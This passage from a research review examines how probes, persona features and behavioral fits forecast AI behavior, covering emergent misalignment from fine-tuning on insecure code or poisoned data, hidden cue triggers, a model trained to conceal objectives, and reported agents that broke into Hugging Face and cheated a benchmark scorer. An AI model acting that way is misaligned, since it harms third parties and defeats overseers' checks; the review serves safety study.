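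When the decoded labels are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks of a level, the agent extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, it forms a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the direct route turns out to be impossible. In another, it changes which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but here they rely on selected examples, not a measurement.

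One experiment tested whether the agent's plans improve with time. In 1,000 episodes, the agent had to stand still for five steps before it could act, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the ticks went on.

### Forcing a worse plan

The probes also provided a way to edit the plan. A linear probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding these weights to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that label there. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them, the agent had to travel to the boxes, and in the other half it had to push a box to a target. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it.

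The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, averaged over five probes and 200 levels of each kind. For comparison, Bush and colleagues made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
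| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points for edits to the agent's route. The probe weights' success rate varied much less. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the decoded arrows on squares they had not touched, as expected if the network had formed a new plan around the edit rather than reacting to it one step at a time.

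This is stronger evidence than the maze study provides that an agent uses an internal variable, but the variable is a plan, not a goal. The edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so a successful edit changed the route but left the boxes on the targets. An edit to the goal would have made the agent take the boxes somewhere else. Bush and colleagues did not look for a variable that encodes the goal, and the agent may not have a separate one. The goal of putting boxes on targets could instead be built into the way the network extends paths until they connect a box with a target.

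The agent's behavior also shows signs of planning. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode a version's plan, the more extra levels that version solved, out of 1,000 of medium difficulty, when it had five steps to think first. Both measures rise with training, so the correlation alone can't show that one produces the other, but together with the edits it is good evidence that one does. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues also found that extra thinking time improves the play of networks of the same type. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without memory that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

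### How far the Sokoban plan helps with forecasting

After the first few ticks of a level, an investigator can use the decoded plan to predict where the agent will go on a board new to the agent. However, the investigator has to run the agent on that board to get the plan. Bush and colleagues scored the probes only on boards of the same kind as those in training. For boards that differ from training, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appear during play, they show examples of the agent's plan adapting but do not score the predictions.

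A probe that reads only the raw board is also a weak baseline. A stronger one would fit the obvious goal, "put the boxes on the targets in few moves", and use a Sokoban solver to find the shortest solutions. In the levels with two routes, it would have correctly predicted that the unedited agent takes the short one. The decoded plan should do better when a level has several equally short solutions, or when the agent is about to make a mistake. In the second case, the fitted goal predicts success, whereas the plan may already contain the error. Bush and colleagues did not make this comparison.

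### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues made a comparison of this sort with their language-model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. The agent receives the whole grid as text and reasons briefly before each move. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode a map from the model's activations, and identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The probes placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but recovered the walls poorly. A separate probe for the length of the shortest route to the goal was wrong by about three steps on average, and by slightly less after the model had reasoned.

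Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It rarely recovered a longer plan. At best, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The map became harder to decode as the next move became easier to decode, so the model's activations seem to shift during reasoning from representing the layout of the grid to representing the immediate choice.

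To test whether the decoded map explains the model's behavior, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map and on the real grid. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves followed a shortest route to the goal on the real grid, and about 82.5% followed one on the decoded map. The decoded map lost information that anyone could read from the prompt, and for most grids the simple behavioral account, which used the real grid, was the better predictor.

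The decoded map was more useful for explaining errors. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model makes many of its mistakes because it misrepresents the grid rather than because it fails to pursue the goal. Some of these moves would be optimal on the decoded map by chance, since at least one of the four directions is optimal on almost any map. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

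Arghal and colleagues also did not show that the model uses the information the probes decode. They moved the agent or the goal in a grid, recorded the activations, and copied them into a run on the original grid to see whether the model's move would change. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers always changed it, but that is weak evidence that the model uses any particular variable, because replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid.

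### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model in grids with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. They then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Its moves were optimal 97.2% of the time, and 75% of the suboptimal moves took it closer to the key.

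In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent unaffected by the key would presumably have done so about half the time. The model also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%).

Koch and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need, but they had learned this in an environment where keys were scarce. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the language model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. The prompt is another possible explanation. Even in grids without a door, it included the information that keys unlock doors and an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocked the path. A model that applied this instruction too broadly would behave the same way without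 valuing keys.

The goal "reach the goal square in as few steps as possible" fits nearly all of the model's moves in the grids without a door and about three quarters of them in the grids with two routes, but it does not suggest that the model will be drawn to a key. The probes could not have shown this either, because Arghal and colleagues trained their map probe to recognize the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, with no label for a key.

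## Fine-tuned language models that act differently outside their training task

Developers often adapt a language model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behavior far outside that job. It suits a comparison of forecasts because researchers choose the training data and can compare the fine-tuned model's behavior and activations with those of the original.

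### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help that didn't mention security. Every answer was code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. On new requests of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

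Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

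They compared these models with three controls, none of which became misaligned in the same way:

- models trained on secure code
- models trained to comply with harmful requests
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

The third control is the most informative because it used the same training answers as the main experiment. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the answers seem to express matters, not just their content.

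The effect can also occur without training on code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and deleted the instruction from the resulting data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on these sequences also gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on insecure code were likewise misaligned more often when they had to answer as a Python string.

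The training answers are consistent with many goals. A goal of writing vulnerable code doesn't predict how the model will answer a question about ruling the world, while a goal of harming the user predicts that it will also give bad medical advice. Neither goal predicts praise for the Nazis, which these models also produced. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization.

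### Misalignment that needs a cue

Later work found that a model can pass the eight questions and still be misaligned in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior looks acceptable. All three lowered misalignment on the standard questions, often to zero. Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the training data.

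In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The table gives the results for the other mixtures and remedies, averaged over all eight questions.

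| Model and training | Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | Request framed as class material |

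Later training removed most of the effect, but not all of it, even when the cue was present (third row), much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preferences from their first stage of training. The result in the last row changes the earlier conclusion about the teaching control, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue.

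Some cues that trigger misaligned behavior are hard to anticipate. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior appropriate, then omits it during use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then led the model to give misaligned answers. They did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

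In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most models. Restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to almost 100%, and the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates. With some instructions, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seed, so the training data alone could not have predicted how any one of them would behave.

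The remedies worked better when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. Repeating the inoculation instruction then brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and left full reinforcement learning to later work.

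### Finding a persona inside the model

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and only a few are active at a time.

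Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle of the model, and it found 2.1 million features. They then took these steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 features and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether this made its answers misaligned. This is called steering.
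3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the fine-tuned models' activations, to see whether their answers improved.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

The strongest of the ten remaining features, called the "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers in the manner of a comic villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

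Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The documents they linked to these features, out of a million from the web, included recurring stories about villains and domination.

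Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work at Anthropic in 2025, instead started from a named trait. The method, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A program turns the description into instructions to show the trait or avoid it, and records the model's activations as it answers under each. The persona vector is

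*v* = (mean activation when showing the trait) − (mean activation when avoiding it).

Adding α*v* to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

Steering shows that a direction can change behavior, but fine-tuning might change behavior in some other way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, removing a persona direction from the model during fine-tuning. After two passes through the training data, the misalignment rate was 0.024% with the direction removed and 25.3% without the removal. Removing random directions had little effect. Removing the persona direction just while the model generated its answers eliminated only part of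 the misalignment, either because misalignment also arises in other ways or because that intervention was weaker.

### Forecasting how far the behavior spreads

Persona features separate misaligned models from aligned ones very well. When Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models, the rise in the toxic persona feature classified every model correctly, and a single test question was enough. However, they chose the feature using some of these models, so part of that accuracy comes from the selection. Sorting models that have already been tested is also easier than predicting what an untested model will do.

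Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data come closer to forecasting misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers suggest monitoring such features as an early warning.

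Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still left models misaligned when they had to answer as a Python string. The feature may therefore have been detecting misalignment that the standard questions missed. But the two teams diluted the code with different data, and neither measured both the feature and the Python-string answers in the same model. Someone who knew the training data could also have found the problem by asking for answers as Python strings, without examining the model's internals.

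Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made forecasts from behavior alone. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and measured how often each did so on the training topic (*p*_in) and on another topic (*p*_out). The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out rates near 0% and 100%. To take invented numbers, suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe home-repair advice 16% of the time. At 84% for medical advice, the forecast for home repair is 31%.

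Once the line is known, a forecaster needs only a model's behavior on the training topic to predict its behavior on other topics. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and forecast the fifth. The forecasts explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Like Brown and Young's forecasts from training history, they depend on similar models that someone has already tested outside the training topic.

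Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the same line, but changing which layers were trained made more difference. For home-repair advice after medical training, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Two models can therefore be equally unsafe on the training topic but differ outside it, so knowing which layers were trained allows a better forecast than knowing only how unsafe a model is on that topic. This wasn't true for flattery, which spread almost completely in either case.

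A third forecast uses the training data and the original model's activations before any fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied parentheses) averaged those activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

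That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The team grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20, which smooths out noise, and reported the best-performing layer, although the pattern held across many layers. Prompts that allow more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to three of the four datasets.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
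| From behavior (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Answers on the training topic, and similar models tested on the other topic | How often the behavior appears on the other topic | Median of 67% of variation explained for unsafe advice, 94% for flattery |
| From training data (Li, Dai and colleagues) | Training prompts and the original model's activations | Which prompts draw harmful answers | Average rank correlation of −0.73 |
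| From a persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | Activations before and after fine-tuning, and a feature already identified | Whether the model is misaligned | Perfect separation, partly on models used to find the feature |

We can't rank the methods from these results because each team predicted something different. A direct comparison would use all three methods to predict how the same untested models behave, including some with hidden cues. Still, like Huang and colleagues' forecasts of correct answers, the results suggest that internal measurements improve predictions most when conditions differ sharply from those in which an observer has seen the model.

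Li, Dai and colleagues compared internal predictors on one narrow problem. They added random tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to the ends of the eight standard questions, which greatly changed how harmful the answers were. Distance from the training data had almost no correlation with these changes. A misalignment direction of the kind found in earlier studies had correlations of 0.34, −0.06 and 0.69 in three models. A direction fitted to each fine-tuned model's harmfulness on other prompts had correlations of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.75, so the best predictor required testing the fine-tuned model's behavior first.

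### A goal, a trait or a style?

The persona features don't clearly encode an outcome that the model acts to bring about, as a represented goal would. The toxic persona activates on a kind of speech and changes how a model responds to many questions, so it is closer to a trait. The sarcasm features are closer to styles, since a satirical list of bad advice and a sincere one may contain the same words. Persona vectors can also be purely stylistic, like those for humor and rudeness in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

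Different features also produce different kinds of harm. When Wang and colleagues steered with the toxic persona, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the related point that a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviors account for it.

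Knowing a model's traits supports different predictions from knowing its goals. If a model has become malicious in manner, we would expect unpleasant answers on many topics, but we wouldn't know what it would try to bring about, or whether it would look for another way if its first attempt failed. Blocking the model's path to an outcome or devaluing that outcome could reveal a goal, but steering the model towards a persona and scoring its answers can't. A model that imitates a villain may also take on the villain's goals, and Ngo and colleagues' point about models that represent the goals of the people they imitate applies here, but this is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

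Even if the persona is a trait, it doesn't appear equally in all contexts. Li, Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with original models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models' harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, but the other models' harmfulness had no consistent relation to that distance. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

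The directions also vary with the training data. In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. When Li, Dai and colleagues removed the medical model's own direction, its misalignment rate fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. An investigator who learned to recognize misalignment from one kind of fine-tuning could therefore make the wrong forecast about another.

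These findings are compatible with a causal role for personas. Fine-tuning may strengthen a character that the model could already imitate, while the training data determine which prompts bring that character out. If so, predicting the model's behavior accurately requires knowing both the persona's direction and the conditions that activate it.

### Hidden objectives and uncertain motives

In the hidden-objective audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained an objective into a language model and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model first learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs during training, and was then trained to hide these beliefs. One belief was that reward models rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Wang and colleagues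 report that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the unwanted behavior and trace it to the training data.

*Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning, and ranks the words by how much their scores changed. For this model, it ranked words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language named in another of the beliefs) near the top. Several top entries were versions of "AI", which reflects the common theme of the beliefs. An auditor without the list of beliefs would still have to work out why these words mattered.

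This model is a better candidate for having a goal than the models trained on insecure code, because one objective could connect all 52 beliefs. Its belief that reward models like chocolate would lead it to add chocolate to recipes only if it acts to get high ratings. But it could instead have 52 separate habits, such as one for recipes and one for Kotlin code. To find out which, an investigator could tell the model about a new preference of reward models. The model should act on this preference at once if it seeks high ratings, but would have no reason to if it has only separate habits. An observer who had noticed only the chocolate would not know to try this, so identifying the common objective could improve forecasts of the model's behavior.

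Investigators faced a similar attribution problem in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats. Both motives fit the break-in, but they lead to different predictions. Agents that want solutions should lose interest in a test with no stored solutions, while agents that want to get past the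 scorer should keep probing it. METR's attribution is also uncertain, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report by the company noze.
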